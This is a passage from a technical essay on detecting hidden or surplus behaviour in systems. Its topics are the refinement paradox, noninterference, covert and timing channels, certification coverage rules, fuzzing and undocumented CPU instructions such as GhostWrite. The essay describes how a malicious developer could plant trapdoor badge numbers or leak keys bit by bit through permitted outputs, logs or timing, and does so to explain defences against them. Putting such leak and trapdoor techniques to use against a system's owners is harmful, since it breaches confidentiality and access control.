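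The drawback is repeated checking. If ten functions pass a file name along, each may check that the file exists, although the first check was enough for honest callers. The extra checks take time to run and add code that must be written and verified. This matters little for a door controller, but it could matter in a routine that runs millions of times a second. Jaeger and Hardin regard the repetition as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

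### Leaking within the rules

Even a total specification usually leaves some choices to the developer. A specification for sorting, for example, fixes the order of the result but not the method. Developers turn the specification into a program by refinement, often in several steps that each settle some of the remaining choices. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines refinement as the subset relation between behaviours, so a program refines its specification exactly when B ⊆ P. This rules out behaviours outside the specification, but a program can still reveal a secret by making its permitted choices depend on that secret. Jeremy Jacob drew attention to this problem in the late 1980s, and computer scientists call it the refinement paradox.

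Jaeger and Hardin reduce the problem to an operation that takes no input and returns either true or false. The specification allows either result on every call. Their malicious program stores a private key as a whole number. On each call, it returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number and drops any remainder.

Suppose the key is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The program steps through 13, 6, 3 and 1, answering false, true, false and false. An accomplice who reads false as 1 and true as 0 gets 1, 0, 1, 1, which is the key from right to left. Each answer carries one bit, so 128 calls reveal a 128-bit key. The specification allows all 2^128 possible sequences of answers, including the one that encodes the key, so a tester won't find a wrong answer.

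The controller would have the same weakness if its specification required a log entry for each refused badge but left the wording open. The program could spell out a working badge number in binary, writing "access refused" for a 0 and "entry refused" for a 1. Anyone who could read the log would have the complete number after 64 refusals.

An obvious response is to remove the freedom from the specification. Jaeger and Hardin discuss this for a login system with an operation that may list the accounts in any order. Their malicious program lists them in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a guess the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. Each call can halve the range of possible passwords, so 64 calls would be enough to find a 64-bit password. Requiring ascending order stops this particular leak.

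Doing the same everywhere would require a complete specification, one that determines every result. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical. Most of the specification languages they discuss have no way to require completeness, and no procedure can decide in general whether a specification is complete. Completeness can also be lost during development, for instance when a developer represents an unordered set as a list, which has an order. An author who settles every detail in advance also does much of the programmer's work and makes later improvements harder.

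Jaeger and Hardin themselves suggest that "paradox" may be too strong a word. Refinement compares a program's inputs and outputs with what the specification allows, whereas confidentiality restricts how the program arrives at an output, so there is no reason to expect a check of refinement to guarantee confidentiality. Most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness properties, as Mantel (2001) notes, but in general they do not preserve restrictions on the flow of information. Someone who checks the design for leaks therefore has to check the program too, even if it provably refines the design.

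### Comparing two runs

The Boolean program is bad because its answers depend on the key. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer found a way to forbid this, which they called noninterference. SRI, the California research institute where they worked, summarises it as a requirement that no action by one part of a system can influence what another part later sees. In the original version, deleting all the commands of users with high security clearances must not change anything that users with low clearances observe.

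For secrets such as keys, it is easier to compare two runs. Start the system twice with the same public inputs and different secrets. If an outsider can ever see a difference, the system leaks. In symbols:

for all runs σ and τ in B, if σ and τ have the same public inputs, then an outsider observes the same in both

The Boolean program fails this test because its first answer is true with the key 12 and false with the key 13. A program that always answers true passes, as does one that alternates between true and false, because neither program's answers depend on the key.

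The controller can't satisfy the condition if its whole badge list counts as secret, because anyone who presents a number learns from the door whether that number is on the list. The controller would be useless if it didn't reveal this, so the requirement needs an exception for that information alone. If people present the same numbers at the same times in two runs, and the two badge lists agree about those numbers, then the door, the log and the network messages must be the same in both runs, even if the lists differ about other numbers. A controller that secretly encodes badge numbers in the wording of its log fails this test, because the wording would change with numbers that nobody has presented.

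The exception needs careful wording. If the author had exempted "anything the door's response depends on", for instance, a malicious developer could make the response depend on the whole list.

### Why no rule about single runs is enough

One might hope to get the same result by adding the right prohibitions to P. That cannot work, as a very small example proves. A program holds a secret bit and outputs one bit. There are three candidates:

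| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Output the secret | 0 | 1 | Yes |

There are only four possible runs, one for each combination of secret and output. A fair rule has to accept two harmless programs, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. Together they produce all four runs, so P must contain all four, and the leaking program then satisfies B ⊆ P too. Its run with secret 0 also occurs in the program that always outputs 0, and its run with secret 1 also occurs in the program that always outputs 1, so the leak shows up only when the two runs are compared.

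Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on the whole set of runs. A property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs. A system whose set of runs is B satisfies H if B ∈ H. Besides secrecy, hyperproperties can express requirements such as "the average response time over all runs is under a second", where whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

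This explains the refinement paradox. Refinement removes runs. If every run in B is acceptable, so is every run in any subset of B, so refinement preserves B ⊆ P. But it may not preserve B ∈ H, because removing runs can create a pattern in those that remain. In the Boolean specification, every sequence of answers is possible with every key, so the answers reveal nothing about the key. The malicious developer removes all the runs except those in which the answers encode the key.

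Some hyperproperties do survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are exactly the ones for which every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. The condition in symbols above, which researchers call observational determinism, is one of them. If every pair of runs with the same public inputs looks the same to an outsider, removing runs cannot make a remaining pair look different.

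An author who adopts observational determinism has to apply it to the specification as well. The Boolean specification fails because it permits different answers in runs with the same public inputs, so the author must settle the answer before anyone writes the program. The condition also rules out harmless variation, such as results that arrive in a different order because the computer scheduled its tasks differently. A looser condition, generalized noninterference, allows such variation. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. A refinement can remove that third run, so a developer who uses the looser condition has to check it again after each refinement.

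A requirement about two runs is harder to check than one about single runs, but still feasible. Clarkson and Schneider describe how to pair two copies of a system and treat them as one larger system. "The two copies never show an outsider different results" is then an ordinary safety property of the pair, provable with an invariant. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that for models with finitely many states a computer can do the whole check automatically. Observational determinism is among the easier conditions to check because it has the form "for all pairs of runs". Conditions that mix "for all runs" with "there is a run", such as generalized noninterference, are harder, and each further alternation between the two adds another exponential to the complexity of the check. Researchers have also proved noninterference for some real systems.

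### Covert channels

Butler Lampson posed a practical version of this problem in 1973, nine years before Goguen and Meseguer's definition. The confinement problem, as he called it, is how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Blocking its messages and files isn't enough, because two cooperating programs can signal through almost anything they share. Lampson called a channel covert if it was not intended to transfer information at all.

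The US government later required makers of high-security operating systems to search for covert channels. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written mainly by Virgil Gligor, explains how. It assumes that a program with access to secrets contains hidden malicious code that tries to send information to a cooperating program without such access. The guide separates storage channels, in which the sender changes something stored that the receiver can detect, from timing channels, in which the sender affects how long something takes. The simplest timing channel arises when both programs share a processor. At each agreed moment, the sender runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0, and the receiver detects whether the processor was busy.

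A storage channel can follow directly from the specification. In Unix, a user cannot remove a directory that still contains files. Suppose a high-security program can put files into a directory that a low-security program may try to remove. The high-security program can send a 1 by leaving a file there, so that the removal fails with an error message, or a 0 by deleting the file, so that the removal succeeds. Multics, an older operating system, let users remove directories with files in them, so it did not have this channel. The National Computer Security Center observes that Unix cannot close the channel without changing a rule that existing programs may depend on. The error message is required, so a version of Unix without the leak would not meet the specification.

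Since designers cannot remove every such channel, they measure how fast information can pass through it. A simple estimate in bits per second is

bandwidth = 1 / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs)

where T_r is the average time to read a bit and prepare for the next one, T_s is the average time to set a bit, and T_cs is the time the computer takes to switch between the two programs. Gligor applies this to Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with a table of limited size for files in use. The sender fills the table or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file. Reading takes 12.1 milliseconds, setting takes 3.05, and each switch takes 3, which makes about 47 bits per second. The directory channel on the same machine manages only about one bit every 1.75 seconds.

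The simple formula assumes that zeros and ones take about equally long. If one of them is much quicker, a clever sender can choose a code that uses it more often. To allow for this, let N(t) be the number of different messages that the sender could transmit in time t. The channel's capacity is then

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t → ∞

If every bit takes T seconds, N(t) is 2^(t/T) and C is 1/T, as in the simple formula. Both methods assume that no other programs are running. In practice, other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but there is no guarantee that they will be running.

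Designers can eliminate a channel by giving each security level its own share of the resource, although this often wastes capacity. They can also slow the channel down. For example, many systems number running programs consecutively, so a receiver can tell from gaps in the numbers whether another program has started one. This leaks between 10 and 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random reduces the leak to almost nothing with little overhead. Making the clock that programs see less precise also slows channels, and it reduced one system's performance by only 5–6%. A third option is to record possible uses of the channel and look for offenders afterwards. This is difficult because the same operations have innocent uses, and a sender can encrypt the message so that it looks like noise.

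The official guidelines suggested eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, limiting any that remained to 1 bit per second where possible, and ignoring those slower than 0.1. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies these figures, and gives two examples to show that the tolerable rate depends on the secret. A system for classified satellite images might hold 10,000 images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak at most 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, which might be tolerable. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. To keep a key from leaking in full during eight hours of use, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second.

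A badge number also has 64 bits, and a badge may stay valid for years. Even at 0.002 bits per second, a channel would leak a working number in about nine hours. Slowing the channel therefore does little to secure the controller unless the building also replaces its badges often.

### What the specification observes

A side channel differs from a covert channel in that the program leaks information by accident rather than on purpose. One example is the controller's slower rejection, mentioned earlier, of numbers that resemble a listed one, which happens if the program compares numbers byte by byte and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can time the rejections can then find a listed number one byte at a time, with at most 256 attempts for each. An eight-byte number takes at most 2,048 attempts this way, compared with up to 2^64 to guess the whole number at once.

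The frame condition does not help, because none of the controller's five variables records time. Noninterference does not help either if the outsider in its definition sees only the door, the log and the network messages. Jaeger and Hardin make the same point with the login system. They improve its specification so that the list of accounts can depend only on which accounts exist. Their malicious program still meets the specification because it returns exactly the right list, but it first waits 10 units of time if the administrator's password is below the guess and 20 if it is not.

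Let obs be the function that takes everything physically going on in a run and keeps only what the specification covers. Verification then establishes

obs(B) ⊆ P

A specification can rule out "everything else" only within the kinds of behavior it covers. Most specifications leave out how long a program takes and how much power it uses. Both can vary with the data, and an attacker can measure them with a stopwatch or a current meter.

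Inputs can fall outside the model too. Jaeger and Hardin describe a flaw in a standard interface for devices that store encryption keys. The device is meant to encrypt and decrypt messages without revealing a key. It can also export one key encrypted under another, so that the owner can transfer keys to another device. In a model that treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types of data, one can prove that no sequence of commands reveals a key. On the real device both are strings of bits, so the owner can export an encrypted key and ask the device to decrypt it as if it were a message. The device then returns the key.

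An author who knows about such a gap can extend the specification, for instance by requiring the controller to respond to every refused badge exactly 200 milliseconds after it arrives. This would defeat the byte-by-byte attack by someone at the card reader. But it would also make verification harder, because the developers would have to account for how fast the processor runs and what else it is doing. And it would not stop someone who could measure the current in the controller's power cable and see when the comparison ended.

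## Accounting for every part of a program

Reviewers can check a program against its specification by identifying which requirement each part of the program serves. If they can't find one, either the specification has a gap or the part should not be there. Makers of aircraft software have to do this to get their products certified. They mostly follow DO-178C, a standard that the American and European standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011.

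In a 2007 Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, Chilenski and Kurtz explain the reasoning with a diagram much like Thompson and Whittaker's circles. Testers who only check that they have tested every requirement will generally find missing functions, but not functions that nobody specified. To find those, they also have to check which parts of the code their tests ran. Engineers call this structural coverage analysis, and one of its purposes is to give confidence that the software has no unintended functions.

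### Tracing in both directions

Engineers first break the customer's requirements into ones detailed enough to program from. They link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A missing link suggests that the program either lacks a required function or contains an extra one. Testers then write tests from the requirements, run them with a tool that records which parts of the code ran, and explain every part that did not run.

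Some legitimate code meets no need that a customer expressed. For example, the door controller's developers might decide that it must restart whenever its program freezes. Engineers call this a derived requirement. Holloway (2019) describes a derived requirement in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* as one that comes from a development decision and not from refining an earlier requirement. Developers could justify almost any surplus code by writing a derived requirement for it, so standard practice is to send all derived requirements to safety specialists. In this case, the specialists might notice that every restart briefly releases the lock.

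*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that only tests derived from requirements count towards coverage, including tests of how the software handles abnormal inputs. If any test counted, a tester who found a branch that had never run could write a test just to run it, and coverage could reach 100% without anyone asking what the branch was for.

### Why some code never runs

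*SWE-189*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, gives four explanations for code that the tests did not run. The examples here are for the door controller.

| Explanation | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Code that rejects a message of the wrong length, which the specification forgot to mention | Add the requirement and test it |
| Missing test | Code that logs refused badges, when no test presented one | Write the test from the existing requirement |
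| Dead code | A leftover routine for a card reader that nobody uses any more | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Code for a display that this model does not have | Keep it, but show that it cannot run here |

An extra function can survive this procedure if a team writes a requirement to match whatever the code already does, because the function then traces to a requirement. Reviewers therefore have to check whether anyone needs the function, as well as whether the code matches the requirement.

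DO-178C uses "dead code" only for executable code that cannot run, and the broader term "extraneous code" for anything in the program by mistake, whether or not it can run. According to Pothon, developers should remove all extraneous code. They may leave it in the source only if it does not reach the executable program and they have procedures to keep it out of future releases. NASA is more lenient and says that leaving such code in may be acceptable, although the project manager may want to make sure it does not run by accident. Knight Capital's Power Peg supports the stricter rule.

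Deactivated code is there on purpose, so under DO-178C, developers should plan for it from the start. They have to trace it to requirements, develop it like the rest of the code, and design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation. For the unused display, the controller might check its model number at start-up and skip the display code, and testers would have to show that this check works. The standard allows less rigorous development and verification for code that is not meant to run in any configuration.

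### Three measures of coverage

Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Suppose a programmer has hidden a trapdoor for one unlisted badge number, K, in a separate branch:

- If the badge is on the list, open the door.
- Otherwise, if the badge number is K, open the door.

The testers present some listed badges and some unlisted ones. They almost certainly won't pick K by luck, so the second instruction to open the door won't run. It shows up as unexecuted code, and a reviewer who looks for the requirement behind it finds none.

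The programmer could avoid this by putting both conditions on one line:

- If the badge is on the list or its number is K, open the door.

Testing any listed badge now runs the whole line, so statement coverage is complete. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. Tests can meet this requirement too without exposing the trapdoor, because a listed badge makes the decision true and an ordinary unlisted badge makes it false.

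Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires testers to show that each condition within a decision can independently change the result. For the condition "its number is K", they would need a test in which K opens the door without being on the list. No requirement calls for such a test, so the condition remains uncovered and someone has to explain it.

DO-178C grades software by how bad a failure would be. It requires statement coverage at level C and adds decision coverage at level B and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

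MC/DC is popular because it requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. Suppose the door should open only if ten conditions are all true: the badge is on the list, it has not expired, the building is open, and so on. Trying every combination would take 2^10 = 1,024 tests. MC/DC takes only 11, one with every condition true and ten that each make a different condition false.

In its strict form, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests. For each condition, two tests must differ only in that condition and give different results. We can draw each test as a dot and, for each condition, a line joining one such pair. The n lines cannot form a closed loop, because going round it would change each condition on it exactly once and so could not lead back to the first test. Drawing n lines without a loop takes at least n + 1 dots.

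DO-178C also accepts a looser form called masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change between the two tests as long as those changes cannot affect the result. This form sometimes needs fewer tests. For "(A and B) or (C and D)", the strict form needs at least five, but the looser form needs only four: 1100, 0011, 0101 and 1010, where the digits stand for A, B, C and D, and 1 means true. The ten-condition door needs the same number of tests under both forms, because a false condition affects the result there only when the other nine are true.

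### What full coverage can miss

The 11 tests leave 1,013 combinations untried, so they can miss a simple mistake. Suppose the code should require that the badge has not expired *and* that the building is open, but the programmer wrote that these two conditions must be *equal*. The door stays shut when only one of them is false, so the tests pass. But it opens when both are false, so an expired badge works when the building is closed. A coverage tool that treats the comparison as one condition would still report 100% coverage. NASA likewise warns that running code in a test does not mean testing it in every situation.

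Extra code can also run in every test. If the controller e-mailed its badge list to a stranger after reading each badge, the tests would run that code too. Coverage analysis would show nothing unusual, and a reviewer would have to notice that the e-mail served no requirement. Engineers therefore need the links from code back to requirements even when coverage is complete.

DO-178C also requires checks for anything extra that arises between components or during compilation. Testers have to analyse how thoroughly their tests exercised the flow of data and control between components. At level A, they also have to verify any code that the compiler or a similar tool added without a direct counterpart in the source. Chilenski and Kurtz found that exempting lower levels from this second check was too lenient for object-oriented languages, whose compilers insert code to create and destroy objects.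 They concluded that level B and C projects that use object-oriented features should also either trace the compiled code to the source or measure coverage of both.

### A badge hidden in the data

The programmer could instead leave the code alone and add K to the badge list. The program's only instruction is to open the door if the badge is on the list. Testing one listed badge and one unlisted badge gives 100% coverage of that decision by all three measures, and every line traces to a requirement, but K still opens the door.

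The controller even meets its specification, which requires the door to open for any badge on the list. For K to count as an extra, the specification must also define what belongs on the list, for example by requiring every number to match a current badge in the building's staff records. Someone can then check the entries one by one, which is much easier than testing 2^64 badge numbers. If there are 500 entries and 499 current badges, one entry needs explaining. This check won't help if the programmer can also add a fake employee to the staff records.

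DO-178C introduced rules for this sort of data, which it calls parameter data items. Pothon explains that developers must write requirements for the data's structure and attributes and, where applicable, its values. They then have to verify that:

- the data file meets these requirements and contains no unintended element
- the values are correct and consistent with each other
- the check has covered every element.

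Developers may verify a new data file without verifying the whole program again, but only if they have already shown that the program handles every value within the permitted limits and copes with malformed files. If a building's badge list changed every week, for example, they would only have to recheck the list.

Coverage therefore becomes less informative as more of a program's behaviour depends on its data rather than its code. An interpreter, which carries out instructions stored in a file, is an extreme case. Testers could cover every line of the interpreter and learn almost nothing about what a particular file will make it do. A trained neural network raises a similar problem. The program that runs it is fairly short and does the same arithmetic on every input, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can trace individually to requirements.

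### Two security regimes

DO-178C mainly guards against mistakes. Governments that buy computers for secret work also have to worry about programmers who hide functions on purpose, and both the United States and Russia made rules requiring evaluators to account for the code.

The American criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in 1985. The highest class, A1, added no security features to those of the class below but required much stronger evidence. Developers had to write a formal specification of the part of the system that enforced security, show that it agreed with a mathematical model of the security policy, and map it to the source code. They also needed tools to compare each new version with the previous one and confirm that only the intended changes had been made.

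According to Gligor's *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems* (1993), the mapping could be informal, but every element of the specification needed corresponding code, and developers had to describe any code that was left over. For Honeywell's Secure Communication Processor, developers labelled each line of code and attached the labels to the matching statements in the specification.

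A lot of code was often left unmapped. Some of it managed memory out of users' sight. Some checked inputs to protect the security mechanism itself, and some kept audit records, measured performance or helped programmers find bugs. The Orange Book told designers to leave out modules that protection did not need, but it did not ban all unmapped code. Developers had to analyse the effects of any that remained, especially whether it created a new way for information to leak. Gligor notes that practical work on these mappings concentrated on access rules and covert channels, so even a completed mapping gave little evidence about other kinds of extra behaviour.

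Russia's rules went into more detail about the code. The State Technical Commission (Гостехкомиссия), a body under the Russian president, set them out in *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* ("Protection against unauthorised access to information", 1999). They covered Russian and imported security software, except cryptographic software. They defined "undeclared capabilities" as functions that the documentation omits or describes incorrectly, and that could be used to breach the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information. These included functions that a programmer had planted to start under particular conditions.

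There were four levels of control, each with the checks of the level below it and some new ones:

| Level | Sufficient for | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confidential information | Documentation and source code, a checksum for every file, a search for missing or surplus files, and a check that the source matches the executable code |
| 3 | Secret | A search for surplus procedures, an analysis of how procedures call each other and share data, and tests that compare the routes the program takes with those found in the source |
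| 2 | Top secret | Analysis and testing of individual branches, a search for dangerous programming constructs, and a comparison of the code's algorithm with the documented one |
| 1 | "Special importance", the highest grade | Certified compilers for matching source to executable code, and a search for dangerous constructs by meaning as well as form |

A separate branch for badge K could go undetected at level 4, where evaluators look only for surplus files, and at level 3, because the procedure that contains it has a legitimate purpose. At level 2, evaluators would list the branch, check whether it ran, and compare it with the documented algorithm. But even level 1 did not explicitly require anyone to check each entry in a data table against an authorisation, so an entry for K in the badge list could probably have gone undetected.

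The definition also covered only functions that were both undocumented and potentially harmful, so a developer could make a dangerous function "declared" by describing it accurately in the manual. An evaluator would then have to object to the function on other grounds.

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (ФСТЭК России) took over the Commission's work and later introduced a different scheme. The current version, *Требования по безопасности информации, устанавливающие уровни доверия к средствам технической защиты информации* (2020), sets requirements for levels of trust in security products. It replaced a 2018 version on 1 January 2021 and has six levels, with 6 the lowest. At every level, manufacturers and laboratories test for both vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities. They also have to examine the hardware, starting with a list of chips that someone could use in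 an attack. Level 4 adds a mathematically proved security model and a search for covert channels.

The newer rules also require developers, from level 5, to deal with components taken from elsewhere that they cannot fully document. They must either obtain the missing information, for example by reverse engineering, or add protections that block any dangerous capabilities the component may have. After certification, the manufacturer must keep looking for undeclared capabilities, and at level 4 it must, within 48 hours of finding a flaw, tell users how to protect themselves. A separate notice, ФСТЭК России's *Об утверждении Методики выявления уязвимостей и недекларированных возможностей в программном обеспечении* (2021), made a new method for finding vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities mandatory from 1 April 2021.

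### The Overarching Properties

Aviation engineers have also been working on an approach that tolerates some surplus parts. In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on simplifying certification. The group wanted to reduce the many objectives in existing standards to a few general ones, which they first called "meta-objectives" and later the Overarching Properties. They presented three properties to the public in Texas in September 2016. According to Holloway, a NASA researcher who worked on them, reactions ranged from fury to enthusiasm.

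The group settled the wording in April 2019, and Holloway's explanation appeared that July. Intent requires that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior", so the specification must accurately record what the people with a say in the product need, including what they want it never to do. Correctness requires that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" when it runs "under foreseeable operating conditions". Innocuity requires that if the product contains anything its specification does not call for, that extra part has "no unacceptable impact", meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

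Holloway gives two reasons not to ban parts that the specification does not require. Developers may want to reuse an existing component when they need only some of it. Innocuity also provides a second check on derived requirements, in case one of them introduces a hazard.

The properties are an optional alternative to DO-178C. It has been harder to agree on how to judge whether a product has them. The group tried writing criteria for products and for development processes, but European case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in both. The group then turned to written arguments, in which applicants explain why their evidence is good enough, and published a guide to these in January 2022. Daw and Holloway list trials on a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area, an aircraft's auxiliary power unit and several programming tools. In one trial, engineers could establish innocuity, but not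 intent or correctness, for a neural network that monitors a battery.

### Absence or harmlessness

Suppose a part of the controller's program serves no requirement and has no known harmful effect. Under DO-178C, the developers should normally remove it. Under the Overarching Properties, they may keep it if they can show that it is harmless.

The main advantage of removing a part that no requirement calls for is that reviewers don't have to predict what it might do in every circumstance. The decision also stays valid when circumstances change.

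Removing surplus parts also prevents harmful combinations. Twenty surplus parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to assess, not counting combinations with parts the product needs. Assessors can dismiss most of these in groups because they obviously can't interact, but only if they know enough about the parts. Deleting a part removes the need to assess any combination that includes it.

The argument for keeping unused code that is judged harmless is strongest when developers reuse software. Suppose the controller needs three functions from a clock library that has 200. To remove the other 197, its developers would have to maintain their own version of the library and adapt every security update to it, and they could easily introduce a fault. If the unused functions only convert dates between calendars, it would probably be easier and safer to keep them after checking that they cannot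 affect the lock, the log or the network. A strict rule can also encourage people to invent requirements for code they want to keep, which tidies the records without making the product safer.

However, the claim that a part is harmless is only as good as the hazard analysis behind it. Holloway says the safety assessment has to cover the whole implementation, including interactions between surplus and required parts. But the Overarching Properties do not cover how well anyone carries out that assessment. They also assume, without requiring justification, that the people who specify the product know enough to say what they need. If the assessors overlook a hazard, the product can appear to have all three properties and still be dangerous.

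The definition is particularly weak on operating conditions because it covers only "all known" ones, which leaves out any that developers and regulators have not thought of. Holloway warns that people are more likely to consider too few conditions than too many. Ariane 5's engineers made this mistake when they relied on Ariane 4's trajectory.

Holloway acknowledges that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient for approving a product. Supporters have challenged sceptics to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and as of 2019 nobody had done so. This is only modest evidence, because the definitions leave little room for a counterexample. If someone pointed to a dangerous flaw, a supporter could reply that a proper safety assessment would have found it, and that the product therefore did not have all three properties.

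Both approaches depend on tracing to find the surplus parts. Removal seems the better default for code that developers wrote themselves, because they understand it, have tests for what should remain, and can usually delete a surplus function with less work than reassessing it after every change. Removing surplus parts from a bought-in library or chip may be impossible, and an assessment that they are harmless is often the best developers can get. That assessment should be much less reassuring if the supplier might be hostile, because the assessors would be relying on a description from someone with a reason to mislead them.

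## Testing for extra behaviour and what a clean result shows

Testers can run the product and watch what it does instead of relying on the supplier's description. But an ordinary functional test only checks for the output the specification requires, so a door controller that also sends each badge number to a stranger would pass.

To find extra behaviour, testers have to watch more than the output. They can capture the network traffic, list every file that changes, and compare the memory before and after each badge is read. Anything the specification doesn't account for is a finding, even if the door worked correctly. Testers also need to try inputs outside normal use, such as a message of 63 or ten thousand bits, or two badges in the same millisecond.

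### Fuzzing and comparing

A fuzzer is a program that generates such inputs automatically, while a monitor checks each run for signs of a fault. One common monitor, AddressSanitizer, reports runs in which a program misuses its memory. Fuzzing can run on a very large scale because nobody has to work out the right output for each input. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and make new inputs by altering the ones that reached new parts.

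A monitor for memory errors won't detect a door that opens for the wrong person, because a program can do that without misusing its memory. Differential testing can catch some of these cases. Testers give the same inputs to several implementations of one specification and investigate any differences in the results. For example, they would investigate if three companies' controllers held the same badge list but only one opened the door for a particular badge number.

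Testers can also compare two runs of the same program. Baez (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, looked for information leaks in Java libraries by searching for similar inputs that made the software behave as differently as possible. Noninterference requires a similar comparison, but a fuzzer only samples the pairs of runs, while a proof covers all of them.

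Differential testing misses an error when every implementation gives the same wrong answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the best-known experiment on this, in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Differential testing still catches errors when the versions give different answers.

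### Searching processors for undocumented instructions

Processors are good subjects for this kind of search because their makers publish manuals that list the instructions, so any other instruction a chip carries out is extra behaviour. The search is difficult because an instruction for an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows about 1.3 × 10^36 combinations.

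Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, reduced the number of byte sequences to test to about 100 million with a tool called Sandsifter. It starts with 15 zero bytes, runs them as an instruction, and observes how many bytes the processor used. It then adds one to the last byte used and runs the result. If the length or the type of error changes, the search continues from the new last byte. After trying all 256 values of a byte, it moves back to the previous one. The search skips quickly over bytes that only hold data, such as a number to be added, because changing them rarely affects the length.

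To measure the length of an unknown instruction, Domas placed its first byte at the end of a region of memory that the processor could execute, and the rest in a region that it couldn't. If the processor tried to fetch a byte from the second region, the instruction was longer than the part in the first, so the tool moved one more byte into the first region and repeated the test. The tool could also detect instructions reserved for the operating system, because the processor gives one error for an instruction that doesn't exist and another for one the program isn't allowed to use.

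Sandsifter then compared the results with the output of a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions and was presumably written from the manuals. An instruction that the chip accepted but the disassembler didn't recognise was probably undocumented. Domas tested nine processors and found such instructions on chips from Intel, AMD and VIA. Some of those on an Intel chip from 2012 did not appear in Intel's manual until December 2016. On one processor, which Domas did not name, an instruction that any ordinary program could run appeared to freeze the whole chip.

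Because of the shortcut that makes its search feasible, Sandsifter would probably miss special behaviour that an instruction showed only when its data was one particular number. An instruction can also depend on a hidden setting. Domas (2018), in *God Mode Unlocked*, looked for one that worked only when a certain bit in the processor's configuration was on, and narrowed the possibilities to 2,752 bits. A Sandsifter scan takes about a day, so scanning once for each bit would have taken seven and a half years.

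In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, used differential testing instead. They ran a fuzzer called RISCVuzz on five processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may build chips for. In a release carried by the science news service idw, Michael Schwarz, one of the researchers, compared the method to entering 0000 on five hotel safes. If four stay locked and the fifth opens, something is probably wrong with the fifth.

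The researchers' most serious discovery was GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 processor. Normally, a processor translates every memory address a program uses and checks whether the program may use it. A faulty instruction on the C910 skipped this step and wrote directly to whatever physical address the program gave. Any program could therefore change any part of memory, including the operating system. In one attack, the researchers altered the function that reports which user is running a program so that it always reported the administrator.

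Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *RISCover*, extended the search to eight processors from three makers. A server sends each chip the same short sequence of instructions, usually three, compares the resulting registers and memory, and reports any chip whose results differ from the majority. The researchers analysed 1.36 billion instructions from real software and made rare instructions more likely to appear in the tests, on the theory that manufacturers had checked those least. The fuzzer found GhostWrite in under a second, and also found it on a second chip, the C920. It discovered three ways for an ordinary program to freeze a processor, one within two minutes and all within fifty. One chip accepted 41,943,072 undocumented encodings, although most or all of these may be harmless duplicates of ordinary instructions.

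SiliFuzz, an earlier processor fuzzer, could not have found any of the four flaws because the disassemblers it relies on don't include the instructions involved. A tester who generates inputs from the documentation will tend to miss whatever the documentation omits. One of the freezes also requires three instructions in a row that involve the same register. At 59,205 instructions a second, the highest speed in the study, a chip could try every four-byte pattern in about 20 hours, but it could not try every sequence of three such patterns.

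Thomas and colleagues also had to exclude instructions that gave different results on two cores of the same chip, since these would have produced many false alarms. Excluding them could hide an extra function that worked only intermittently. The test could also miss a function that most of the chips shared, because it would treat the majority's result as normal.

### What the number of clean trials supports

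Suppose a tester runs n random trials and sees no failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

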